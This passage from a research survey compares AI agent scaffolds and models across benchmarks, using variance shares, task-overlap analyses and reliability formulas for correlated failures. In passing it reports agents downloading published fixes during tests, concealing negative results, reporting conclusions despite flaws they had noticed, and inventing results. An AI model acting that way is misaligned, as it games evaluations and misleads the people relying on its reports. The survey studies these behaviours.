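The exceptions in *What Does a Harness Buy?* fit this pattern. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. The output limit cut off the model's reply and ended the run in 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code hit its own limit in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue. The researchers then raised OpenCode's limit on 73 affected tasks, and successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That rise could be chance (p = 0.08), and it would not account for the whole deficit.

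In their medical study, Wang and colleagues compared how often each of five scaffolds produced an answer on the two kinds of task that require a written one, and how good the answers were on tasks that all five answered. For the same model and kind of task, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On the tasks that all five answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. ZeroClaw, the weakest scaffold, reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs of Qwen3.6-35B on clinical calculations.

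Scaffolds that reliably deliver an answer tend to give the same model similar scores, but one that often fails to do so can lower the model's score by dozens of points. These failures are real scaffold effects, since a user would also get no answer. But they depend on settings that a developer can change in minutes, and they may be gone in a later release.

### The tasks and models in the comparison

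The choice of scaffold can matter a lot on one set of tasks and little on another. On the 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 in both of its OpenCode runs, but 21 and 20 in its two mini-SWE-agent runs. On the 445 easier tasks, its scores in the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart.

*Finding the Right Fit* tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on TUA-Bench (general terminal use), ALE-CLI (professional workflows) and Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks). The table below uses the formula given earlier to split the published scores into shares for model, scaffold and interaction effects. Each agent has only one score per benchmark, so the last column mixes the interaction with noise.

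| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ALE-CLI | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |

The models and scaffolds are the same in all three rows. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model accounts for 88% of the variation in scores because the strongest models solved about half of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved fewer than one in ten. Without DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, the model's share falls to 48%, the scaffold's rises to 11%, and the interaction and noise account for 41%. Scaffolds will therefore look less important in a study that includes weak models than in a study of three similar models.

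In the medical study, the scaffold's share also depended on the task. It averaged 12% but reached 25% for finding facts in long patient records, or 40% if its interaction with the model is included. For multi-step data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, noise accounted for 40% and the model for 36%. Wang and colleagues tested only open-weight models of moderate size, so these shares may not hold for the strongest models.

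### Small samples and missing reruns

*What Does a Harness Buy?* calculated how large a score difference between two scaffolds must be for a test to detect it. With 45 tasks, running each agent once detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a 5-point difference about four times in five. Many published scaffold gains are smaller than 13 points, and some are smaller than 5.

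Reruns are needed even with a sample as large as these 445 tasks, because a single run can suggest a scaffold effect that isn't significant over two runs. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

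Noise can't explain the largest gaps. The paper cites an experiment in which scores from ten reruns of a single agent on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2 to 6 points, far less than a 34-point gap. But noise can explain many of the rankings. In the medical study, each agent ran three times, and the best scaffold had a clear lead over the second best for only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and kind of task. Both were for Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B.

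### The best scaffold depends on the model

Averages over models can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, OpenCode had the largest deficit with one model and the largest lead with another. In the web-browsing tests by Kapoor and colleagues, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

The clearest reversal comes from *Finding the Right Fit*. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 63 on Terminal-Bench 4.

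| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −11 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 | −19 |

Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenHands. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If a rerun flipped 13% of these tasks, as on the hard SWE-bench tasks, about 8 outcomes would change, and some of those changes would cancel out. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands in Pi, which protected it from the scaffold's lack of a default limit.

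The study also reports that the best scaffold changed between benchmarks for four of the five models. The exception was Kimi K3, which scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. Some of the changes are weak evidence, since the DeepSeek Harness was best for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4 by only one task each. A provider's own scaffold was not reliably best for its model. Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks but solved more Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in OpenHands, and GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex.

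In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict this. They used public results from coding benchmarks to estimate the ability of each model and scaffold and the difficulty of each task. Their formula adds the two abilities, subtracts the difficulty and converts the result into a probability of success. It has no term for how well a particular model and scaffold work together. They then predicted which tasks an agent would solve when they had data on its model and its scaffold but not on that combination. The table gives the AUC of their predictions.

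| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How often other agents solved the task | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Task, model and scaffold, with no interaction | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| A model fitted to all the data, including the answers | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The additive formula comes close to the upper bound, so accounting for the interaction between model and scaffold would do little to improve predictions of single outcomes. This doesn't rule out the reversals above, because task difficulty alone predicts most outcomes and a 10-point loss from a bad fit changes only one outcome in ten. Ge and colleagues also warn that their formula may stop working as providers train models together with specialized scaffolds.

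### The case for disclosing the scaffold

Because the order of models can change with the scaffold, Zhang and colleagues argue that a score on a long task means little unless readers know which scaffold produced it. They accept two kinds of comparison. Researchers can run every model in one named scaffold, which gives a ranking valid only for that scaffold, or run every model in several scaffolds and report the scaffold effect, the interaction between model and scaffold, and the number of ranking reversals. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of their models in the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks.

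The stronger claim is that scores of comparable frontier models vary at least as much across scaffolds as across models. Zhang and colleagues say that a full grid of models and scaffolds could refute this, and the available grids support it only partly. In the medical study, the variance across scaffolds was 18% to 64% of the variance across models, depending on the kind of task. In the shares calculated above, the scaffold effect was slightly larger than the model effect on ALE-CLI, slightly smaller on TUA-Bench and tiny on Terminal-Bench 4. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on which effect is larger, because even a modest interaction between model and scaffold can reverse a close ranking.

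Benchmark reports also have to disclose test conditions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* first ran its agents with web access, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, the agents downloaded the published fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. Two scores from the same scaffold aren't comparable if agents could download the fix in only one of the tests.

### What a narrow spread between models shows

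On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standardized scaffold called SEAL, a spread of 4.9 points. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the 9.5-point difference between Claude Opus 4.5's scores in SEAL and in Claude Code. Changing the scaffold can therefore affect scores more than changing the model. These scores are not enough to conclude that SEAL makes the models alike.

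The six models may have been similarly capable to begin with, since they were all leading models at the time. Testing whether the scaffold made their scores converge would require their scores in at least one other scaffold. Part of the spread is noise. If the scores cover the 731 public tasks, and a rerun changes the result on 13% of them, six runs of one unchanged agent would typically span about 2.4 points. The six models' scores span about twice that, so they differ more than reruns do, though not by much.

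*Finding the Right Fit* has the scores needed for such a test. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst of the paper's five models in each scaffold.

| Scaffold | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 14.7 | 14.7 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 12.4 | 8.1 | 42.9 |
| Pi | 11.8 | 10.7 | 54.0 |
| openJiuwen | 3.8 | 8.4 | 46.0 |

On TUA-Bench, openJiuwen brought all five models' scores to between 62.6 and 66.4. Each model scored higher than in the other three scaffolds, so the gap narrowed because the weaker models caught up. On Terminal-Bench 4, the same scaffold left a gap of 46 points. The scores come from single runs, and similar scores don't show that the models solved the same tasks.

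Scores can also bunch together near the top of the scale. In the formula by Ge and colleagues, a scaffold that adds one unit of ability multiplies every model's odds of success by about 2.7. On tasks of equal difficulty, a model that succeeded 50% of the time would rise to 73%, and one that succeeded 90% of the time would rise to 96%. The gap between them falls from 40 points to 23, even though the scaffold added the same ability to both. Harder tasks can widen the gap again. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are only 2 points apart, at 96.9% and 94.9%, but on a subset of 51 hard tasks, Astra solved 46 and Flash solved 30. These two models ran in different scaffolds, and Dan and colleagues chose the hard tasks partly because several models had failed them, so the example illustrates how scores bunch near the top and not the effect of any one scaffold.

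A narrow spread sometimes means that the scaffold has erased the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examined ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records page by page from a deliberately unreliable service, removes duplicates and totals, and submits the result. In the published version, the scaffold handled the paging, retries, cleaning and submission. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a test of seven models, the submissions were byte-for-byte identical.

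The scoring was also faulty, because it checked the form of the submission and scored invented records the same as correct ones. The researchers therefore changed the scaffold and the scoring separately. With the original scaffold, the models tied under either scoring method because their submissions were the same. When the models had to do the work themselves and the scoring compared their records with the correct ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. A scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent leaves nearly all of these decisions to the model, so a narrow spread of scores there more likely means that the models are similarly capable or that the tasks are too easy to separate them.

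## Whether different models in one scaffold solve and fail the same tasks

Researchers can test whether agents fail the same tasks by comparing different models in one scaffold, as in the team with three providers, or one model in different scaffolds. If the scaffold largely determined which tasks an agent can solve, different models in the same scaffold would solve mostly the same tasks, and a single model would solve different tasks in each scaffold.

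### Solved tasks in six scaffolds

Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, made both comparisons. They paired each of three small open-weight coding models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, Zhipu's GLM-4.7-Flash and Mistral's Devstral-Small) with six scaffolds, and ran each of the 18 agents once on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table covers three of the scaffolds.

| Tasks out of 100 | OpenCode | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
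|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by Qwen3-Coder-Next | 61 | 63 | 22 |
| Solved by GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 42 | 51 |
| Solved by Devstral-Small | 44 | 54 | 31 |
| Solved by all three | 34 | 33 | 7 |
| Solved by all three, if successes were independent | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Solved by all three, highest possible | 44 | 42 | 22 |
| Solved by none | 29 | 30 | 38 |

The three models seem to agree closely on which tasks they solve in OpenCode and OpenHands and very little in SWE-agent, but much of the difference comes from Qwen's poor performance in SWE-agent. Qwen solved 57 to 63 tasks in OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent but only 22 in SWE-agent, so the three models could not have shared more than 22 there. In 95% of its failed SWE-agent runs, Qwen stalled, repeated itself or used up its budget before finishing a repair. A small set of shared successes can therefore mean that one model barely works in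 that scaffold.

The three scaffolds look much more alike when one counts failures. In OpenCode, the strongest model, Qwen, failed 39 tasks, and all three models failed 29 of those (74%). In OpenHands, Qwen failed 37, and all three failed 30 of those (81%). In SWE-agent, the strongest model was GLM, which failed 49, and all three failed 38 of those (78%). Using the other two models as backups for the strongest would have solved 7 to 11 more tasks, depending on the scaffold. Some of the tasks that all three failed are probably too hard for any small model, so the scaffold may not be the cause.

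One model also solves different tasks in different scaffolds. GLM solved 15 tasks in all six scaffolds and 62 in at least one. Qwen solved 5 in all six and 79 in at least one. If successes were independent, neither model would have solved even one task in all six. These counts can't be compared directly with the 34 and 33 above, because a task had to be solved in six runs instead of three, and each model did badly in at least one scaffold.

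Across all six scaffolds combined, Qwen solved 16 more tasks than in its best single scaffold, GLM solved 11 more and Devstral 10 more. These gains are slightly larger than the 7 to 11 tasks gained by adding two other models, but they took five extra runs instead of two. Zhao and colleagues warn that with one run per combination, they can't tell whether the scaffolds suit different tasks or whether six attempts simply give a model more chances.

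### Why high pass rates force high overlap

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models in a single scaffold that imitates an AI code editor. The models had 17 tools and up to 100 steps to complete each of 80 programming tasks from eight projects that had never been public. Each model tried every task five times and was counted as solving it if at least one attempt succeeded. The Jaccard overlap between the sets of tasks solved was 0.909 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.932 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

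These figures suggest that two models from different providers are almost as alike as two from the same provider, but GPT-5.2 and Sonnet solved so many of the 80 tasks (76 and 71) that their overlap had to be between 0.84 and 0.93. The overlap would be lowest if Sonnet had solved all 4 tasks that GPT-5.2 failed, because the models would then share 67 successes and together solve all 80 tasks. If their successes were independent, it would be about 0.85. It would be highest, at 71/76, if GPT-5.2 had solved every task that Sonnet solved. Two models that each solved 40 of the 80 tasks could have had any overlap from 0 to 1.

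The failed tasks are more informative. The pass rates and overlaps in IDE-Bench imply the following counts.

| Pair | Tasks failed by each | Overlap of solved tasks | Failed by both | Overlap of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 and 9 | 0.93 | 7 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 and 9 | 0.91 | 3 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 and 10 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.27 |
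| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 4 and 12 | 0.89 | 4 | 0.33 |

The solved tasks overlap by about 0.9 in every row, but the failed tasks overlap by only 0.27 to 0.58. The two Claude models share far more failures than either shares with GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-5.2 failed only four tasks. Sonnet failed three of those four, and Haiku failed seven of Sonnet's nine, which is about the same proportion.

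The benefit of adding a second model therefore depends on which model comes first. GPT-5.2 solves six of the nine tasks that Sonnet fails, while Haiku solves two. Of the four tasks that GPT-5.2 fails, Sonnet solves one, and Codex Max, from the same provider as GPT-5.2, solves none. The counts are so small that one different outcome would noticeably change these shares.

A low overlap can also be misleading. Mateega and colleagues list Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a complementary pair because their overlap is only 0.07. Llama 4 Scout solved just five tasks, and an overlap of 0.07 is only possible if Sonnet solved all five, so the pair covers no more tasks than Sonnet alone. They also suggest Grok 4.1 Fast with Haiku as a less redundant pair. Grok solved 54 tasks but added only one to Haiku's 70, so its main advantage is lower cost.

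Models from two providers failed one IDE-Bench task in almost the same way. The task involved a service that reacts to events, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each passed about 92% of the tests in all five attempts but never solved the task. Mateega and colleagues suspect that the models missed an edge case or an output-format requirement. The task was possible in this scaffold, since GPT-5.2 and Codex Max solved it every time. All 15 models ran only in this scaffold, so IDE-Bench can't show whether their failures would overlap less in another.

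### Failure patterns typical of a scaffold

Two models that fail the same task may do so for different reasons, and their failures on different tasks may be alike. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compares the kinds of failure in runs of MiniMax M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Both models ran in Goose, OpenCode and a version of OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work.

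Each scaffold had a typical pattern that appeared with both models:

- In Goose, most failures were reasoning errors.
- In OpenHands, agents mostly failed at verification or ran out of turns.
- In OpenCode, agents got stuck in idle loops, taking turns without acting, or ran out of time.

Because the patterns appeared with both models, Vats and Golev attribute them to the scaffolds. Within one model, the scaffolds' pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points (four tasks), and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Token use per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Comparing pass rates alone would therefore miss large differences in what went wrong and in token use.

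These patterns are the best evidence here that a scaffold can make models from two providers fail in the same way. A team running both models in OpenCode can expect both to idle until time runs out, though not necessarily on the same tasks.

Zhao and colleagues found much weaker patterns across models. They sorted their 1,100 failed runs into five kinds. The table shows the share of each agent's failures in which the agent stalled, repeated itself or ran out of budget before it finished a repair.

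| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 95% | 35% | 25% |
| AutoCodeRover | 64% | 43% | 11% |

Within one scaffold, the share of failures of this kind varies by a factor of about four to six between models. The models rank in the same order in both scaffolds, which suggests that each model has its own tendency. Across all scaffolds, failures of this kind made up 57% of Qwen's failures, 30% of GLM's and 21% of Devstral's. But the scaffold can strengthen or weaken the tendency, since Qwen's share was 51% in OpenCode and 32% in OpenHands.

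A scaffold can also replace one kind of failure with another. In mini-SWE-agent, 50% of Devstral's failures were stalls or exhausted budgets, and 12% were poorly tested repairs. In OpenHands, stalls and exhausted budgets made up 7% of its failures, and poorly tested repairs made up 24%. In Agentless, which gives the model no way to run commands, the share of poorly tested repairs was 41%. Zhao and colleagues had also switched off Agentless's repair-testing stage, so that share may partly reflect their settings.

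The two studies may disagree because they chose different models, tasks and categories. Two models with similar habits would be more likely to show the same pattern in a scaffold than three with different habits. The labels in Zhao and colleagues' study are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified each run separately and agreed on 784 of the 1,100, and a third reading by Sonnet decided the label for the rest.

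In IDE-Bench, models running in one scaffold with the same tools and instructions also failed in different ways. In 80% to 95% of their failed runs, many open-weight and lightweight models started editing too early, which Mateega and colleagues define as reading fewer than three files before the first edit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly reread the same file in 75% of its failed runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast repeatedly edited the same file in 70%.

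### Five providers inside and outside a shared scaffold

If a shared scaffold makes models fail alike, their failures should differ more when each model runs in its own provider's scaffold. *From Evidence to Action* allows this comparison because it tests five models from five providers, each in its own provider's scaffold and in one shared scaffold, a simple loop built with the Inspect software. It introduces a benchmark in which an agent must collect evidence before acting, such as checking that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. Every agent attempted each case three times.

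The table covers the 131 cases that call for exactly one action. It shows how often the agent took its first action before finishing the required checks, as a share of the runs in which it acted at all.

| Model | Own provider's scaffold | Shared scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37% | 37% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67% | 46% |

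The gap between the highest and lowest rates falls from 30 points to 13 in the shared scaffold, but only because of GLM. Among the other four models, it grows from 9 points to 13. Models from all five providers often act too early across six different scaffolds, so sharing a scaffold is not the main reason they do. The tasks may contribute, because every agent received the same instructions and tools regardless of scaffold.

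GLM's switch from acting too early to not acting, described earlier, comes from the same 131 cases. GLM acted too early in 66% of runs in ZCode, its provider's scaffold, and in 29% in Inspect. It took no action in 1% of runs in ZCode and 37% in Inspect. Its success rate was almost the same, at 32% in ZCode and 31% in Inspect. At a company that issues refunds, the ZCode agent would more often send money without checking, while the Inspect agent would more often leave a valid refund unpaid. The success rates were this close only on these single-action cases. Over all 570 interactive cases, GLM's success rate was 6.8 points higher in Inspect.

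Qwen3.8-Flash had similar success rates in its two scaffolds, 62% and 59%, but did not solve all the same cases. A case counted as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded. By that rule, the results differed on 134 of the 570 cases, with the model solving 75 only in Qwen's own scaffold and 59 only in Inspect. Requiring two successes out of three removes some of the noise, but two sets of three runs in the same scaffold would also differ on some cases.

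Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave agents longer tasks: 100 problems from published science, for which each agent had to plan the research, run experiments and write a report. Six models from five providers ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI. Another agent then read each run's complete files and marked which of 45 failure patterns it found.

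Four patterns, including reporting success while concealing negative results, were among the ten most frequent for all eight agents. A fifth was among the ten most frequent for seven agents and appeared in 82.5% of all runs. In this pattern, the agent notices a serious flaw during self-review and reports the conclusion anyway. Because the patterns recur regardless of the scaffold, Fei and colleagues conclude that the models cause them.

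Their design can't establish this, since no model ran in more than one scaffold. The patterns also appeared in Codex and Gemini CLI, which is evidence that Claude Code isn't their only source. But the three scaffolds may share a weakness, such as letting an agent submit a report without correcting the flaws it has found. Very common patterns also have to overlap across agents, just as the sets of solved tasks do when pass rates are high. A pattern found in four out of five runs will be among the most frequent for almost any agent.

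The rarer patterns differed more, even within Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had 3 runs with invented results, while Qwen3.7-Max had 36. A team that replaced Qwen with either Claude model would probably see less fabrication but still see the self-review failure.

### Shared causes of failure

A category such as "incomplete work" can make unrelated mistakes look alike. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses narrower categories. Its program builds new tests from a benchmark task that an agent fails, and a language model explains each failed run. The program then builds further tests that keep the suspected cause but change the setting, to check whether the mistake recurs. Finally, it groups failures by cause, so an agent that calculates a result but never tries to save it is in a different group from one whose attempt to save fails.

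Huang and colleagues tested 22 agents, made from 15 models and seven scaffolds. They collected 1,244 failures in 565 groups and compared how many groups each pair of agents shared. Nine pairs were closely related, and each consisted of either two versions of GPT-5.6 in the same scaffold or Claude Sonnet 5 in two different scaffolds.

| Pairs of agents | Number of pairs | Groups shared by each pair | Average |
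|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, all in Terminus 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Terminus 2, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands | 6 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| All nine related pairs | 9 | | 0.67 |
| All other pairs | 181 | | 0.19 |

The published averages, 0.67 and 0.19, show that closely related agents share more causes of failure than other pairs do. They don't compare different models in one scaffold with one model in different scaffolds. The averages for that comparison are 1.0 and 0.5, and each comes from only three shared groups.

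The 1.0 also doesn't cover models from different providers, because all three GPT-5.6 models come from OpenAI. Many of the other 181 pairs also consist of two models in Terminus 2, since 15 of the 22 agents used that scaffold, and most of those models come from different providers. The 0.19 combines these pairs with pairs that differ in both model and scaffold.

Unequal numbers of failures weaken the comparison further. Sonnet 5 produced 105 failures in Terminus 2 and 30 to 40 in each of the other three scaffolds, and an agent with more failures has more chances to share one. It also ran out of time in 46% of its Terminus 2 runs, against 12% to 13% in the other scaffolds. When Huang and colleagues counted only completed runs, the six Sonnet pairs shared one group instead of three. The program also chose new tests for each agent based on what it had already found, so the agents did not face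 identical tasks.

Some of the shared groups included models from different providers. Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, both in Terminus 2, kept researching until the run ended and never created the JSON file that the task required. GPT-5.4 nano and two GLM models planned a necessary call but never made it. Only 27 of the 565 groups included failures from more than one agent, although 361 groups contained a single failure and so could not be shared.

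In a separate test, Huang and colleagues ran the agents on a fixed set of 20 generated tasks, and all the tested agents failed the same ten. The researchers checked nine tasks that every agent had failed, and a reference solution passed each one, so these tasks were solvable. They had built all the tasks from ones that agents had already failed, which makes joint failures more likely than in ordinary work.

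### Providers and reruns

The studies compare different numbers of providers within one scaffold, and some can separate real differences from run-to-run noise better than others.

| Study | Providers compared in one scaffold | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Three | One run per task |
| Mateega and colleagues | Eight | Five runs per task, pooled before computing overlap |
| Vats and Golev | Two | Uncertainty estimated by resampling tasks |
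| *From Evidence to Action* | Five | Three runs per case |
| Fei and colleagues | Five | One run per task |
| Huang and colleagues, related model pairs | One | One search for failures per agent |

None of the overlaps reported above is compared with how much results change on a rerun. *What Does a Harness Buy?* makes that comparison, and on its hard tasks only changing the model flipped more results than a rerun did. This suggests that the tasks solved vary more between models in one scaffold than between scaffolds with one model.

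IDE-Bench allows a rough version of the same check, because Mateega and colleagues also report how many tasks each model solved on its first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70, and four more attempts added only one. Five attempts by GPT-5.2 then added six, so for Sonnet, a second provider added more tasks than reruns did. GPT-5.2 solved 68 tasks on its first attempt, and four more attempts added eight. Five attempts by Sonnet then added only one. This order favors the reruns, because GPT-5.2 had only four tasks left to gain when Sonnet's attempts were added.

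## How much independence a second provider adds

A second provider's model helps on the tasks where it succeeds and the first model fails, so its value depends on how often the two fail together. Reliability engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s for N-version programming, which runs several separately written versions of a program and takes the majority's answer. They needed to predict how often the versions would fail at the same time, and their formulas apply to agents with little change.

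### Why separately written programs fail together

If two programs each fail on 18% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.24% of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this prediction is usually too low. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input tends to be hard for every programmer. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on it. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

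P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty. Suppose half of the inputs are trivial, with θ = 0, and the other half have θ = 0.4. The average failure rate is 0.2, so independence predicts 4% joint failures. The true rate is half of 0.4², or 8%, because the variance adds another 4 points. The simple prediction is right only when every input is equally hard.

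Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same development method. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller allowed two methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every input:

P(both fail) = p(A) × p(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

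For agents, an input is a task, a version is one run, and the method is everything that stays fixed between runs, including the scaffold and the model. θ(x) is then the share of reruns in which an agent fails task x. An agent and its rerun both fail with probability p² + Var(θ), which is another way to write the rerun baseline. If a second provider's model fails equally often in the same scaffold, using it for the second run reduces the probability of joint failure by Var(θ) minus the covariance between the two models' θ(x) across tasks.

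A mixed pair never fails together more often than the average of the two same-model pairs, because the average of (θ(X) − θ(Y))² can't be negative. But it can fail together more often than two runs of the stronger model. If X fails every task with probability 0.1 and Y with probability 0.2, two runs of X both fail on 1% of tasks, while X and Y both fail on 2%.

Both formulas describe the average over randomly chosen pairs of versions. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) notes that an engineer usually has to judge one specific pair. The difference matters a great deal for a program that an agent writes once and a company then uses for years, and less for agents that start afresh on every task, since each run is a new draw.

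### A fault in a shared scaffold

Suppose a scaffold has a fault that affects 10% of tasks, such as cutting the end off long test logs. Any model fails with probability 0.9 on those tasks and 0.1 on all others. Each model then fails 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of tasks.

Two models from different providers, both run in this scaffold, fail together on 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 9% of tasks. The formula gives the same result, since p² is 0.0324 and the variance of difficulty is 0.0576, which add up to 0.09. Tasks with the fault account for 8.1 of the 9 percentage points. When the first model fails, the second also fails 50% of the time, compared with 18% if their failures were independent.

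Adding a third provider only lowers the chance that every model fails to 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 7.4%. If the first two models fail, the task very likely involves the fault, so the third model also fails 82% of the time.

A second scaffold with its own fault, also on 10% of tasks, changes the result according to which tasks that fault affects.

| Two models, each failing 18% of tasks | Both fail |
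|---|---|
| Same scaffold | 9.0% |
| Two scaffolds, half of the faulty tasks in common | 5.8% |
| Two scaffolds, faults unrelated | 3.2% |
| Two scaffolds, faults on entirely different tasks | 2.6% |

In the last row, tasks that are hard in one scaffold are always easy in the other, so the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be if failures were independent.

Majority voting among three models in the shared scaffold fails on 12.2% of tasks, compared with 18% for one model and the 8.6% expected if the models failed independently. Voting raises the failure rate on tasks with the fault from 90% to 97%, because a majority of models agrees on the wrong result. A vote among three helps on tasks where each model fails less than half the time and hurts on the rest. Eckhardt and Lee likewise gave a condition that several versions must meet to be a better strategy than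 one.

So far the models have had no weaknesses of their own, which makes the second provider look almost useless. Suppose each provider's model also fails with probability 0.9 on 10% of tasks because of gaps in its training, and that none of these sets of tasks overlap. Every agent now fails 26% of tasks. If their failures were independent, two agents would both fail 6.8% of tasks.

| Pair | Both fail |
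|---|---|
| One model run twice in one scaffold | 17.0% |
| Two providers, one scaffold | 10.6% |
| One model, two scaffolds | 10.6% |
| Two providers, two scaffolds | 4.2% |

A second provider removes the joint failures caused by the first model's own gaps, but not those caused by the scaffold. The 6.4-point gain is the most that a second provider could add here. Models from different providers often give identical wrong answers even without a scaffold, so their gaps partly overlap. If the gaps overlapped completely, the two-provider pair would fail together on 17% of tasks, the same as the rerun.

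In real scaffolds, these probabilities are unknown. If the three small models that Zhao and colleagues ran in OpenCode had failed independently, all three would have failed the same task about 11 times out of 100, but this happened 29 times. Eckhardt and Lee attribute such an excess to differences in task difficulty, but these counts don't show how much of it comes from hard tasks, similar training or OpenCode itself.

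### Changing the provider while the settings stay fixed

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) varied the provider and measured the effect. They gave pairs of agents simulated retail and financial jobs, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Each agent had a list of rules to follow, and ordinary code, not a model, checked whether it had broken any. In the main experiment, the first agent handed its work to the second.

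The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same provider, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pair attempted 6,000 jobs. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Second agent's model | Second agent fails | Both fail | Prediction if independent | Second agent also fails when the first does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
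| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 92% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same provider) | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 97% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different provider) | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 87% | 107 |

In jobs where the first agent broke its rules, a second copy of the same model kept to its own rules 8% of the time, and Google's model did so 13% of the time. Changing the provider therefore added 5 percentage points of coverage, but joint failures were still more than twice as frequent as they would be if the agents failed independently.

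The high joint rates mean that, on most jobs, agents either nearly always failed or nearly always passed. If every job's difficulty were exactly 0 or 1, a second run would fail whenever the first did, and the joint failure rate would equal the single failure rate. The same-model pair comes close, with a joint failure rate of 36.3% against about 38% for each agent alone.

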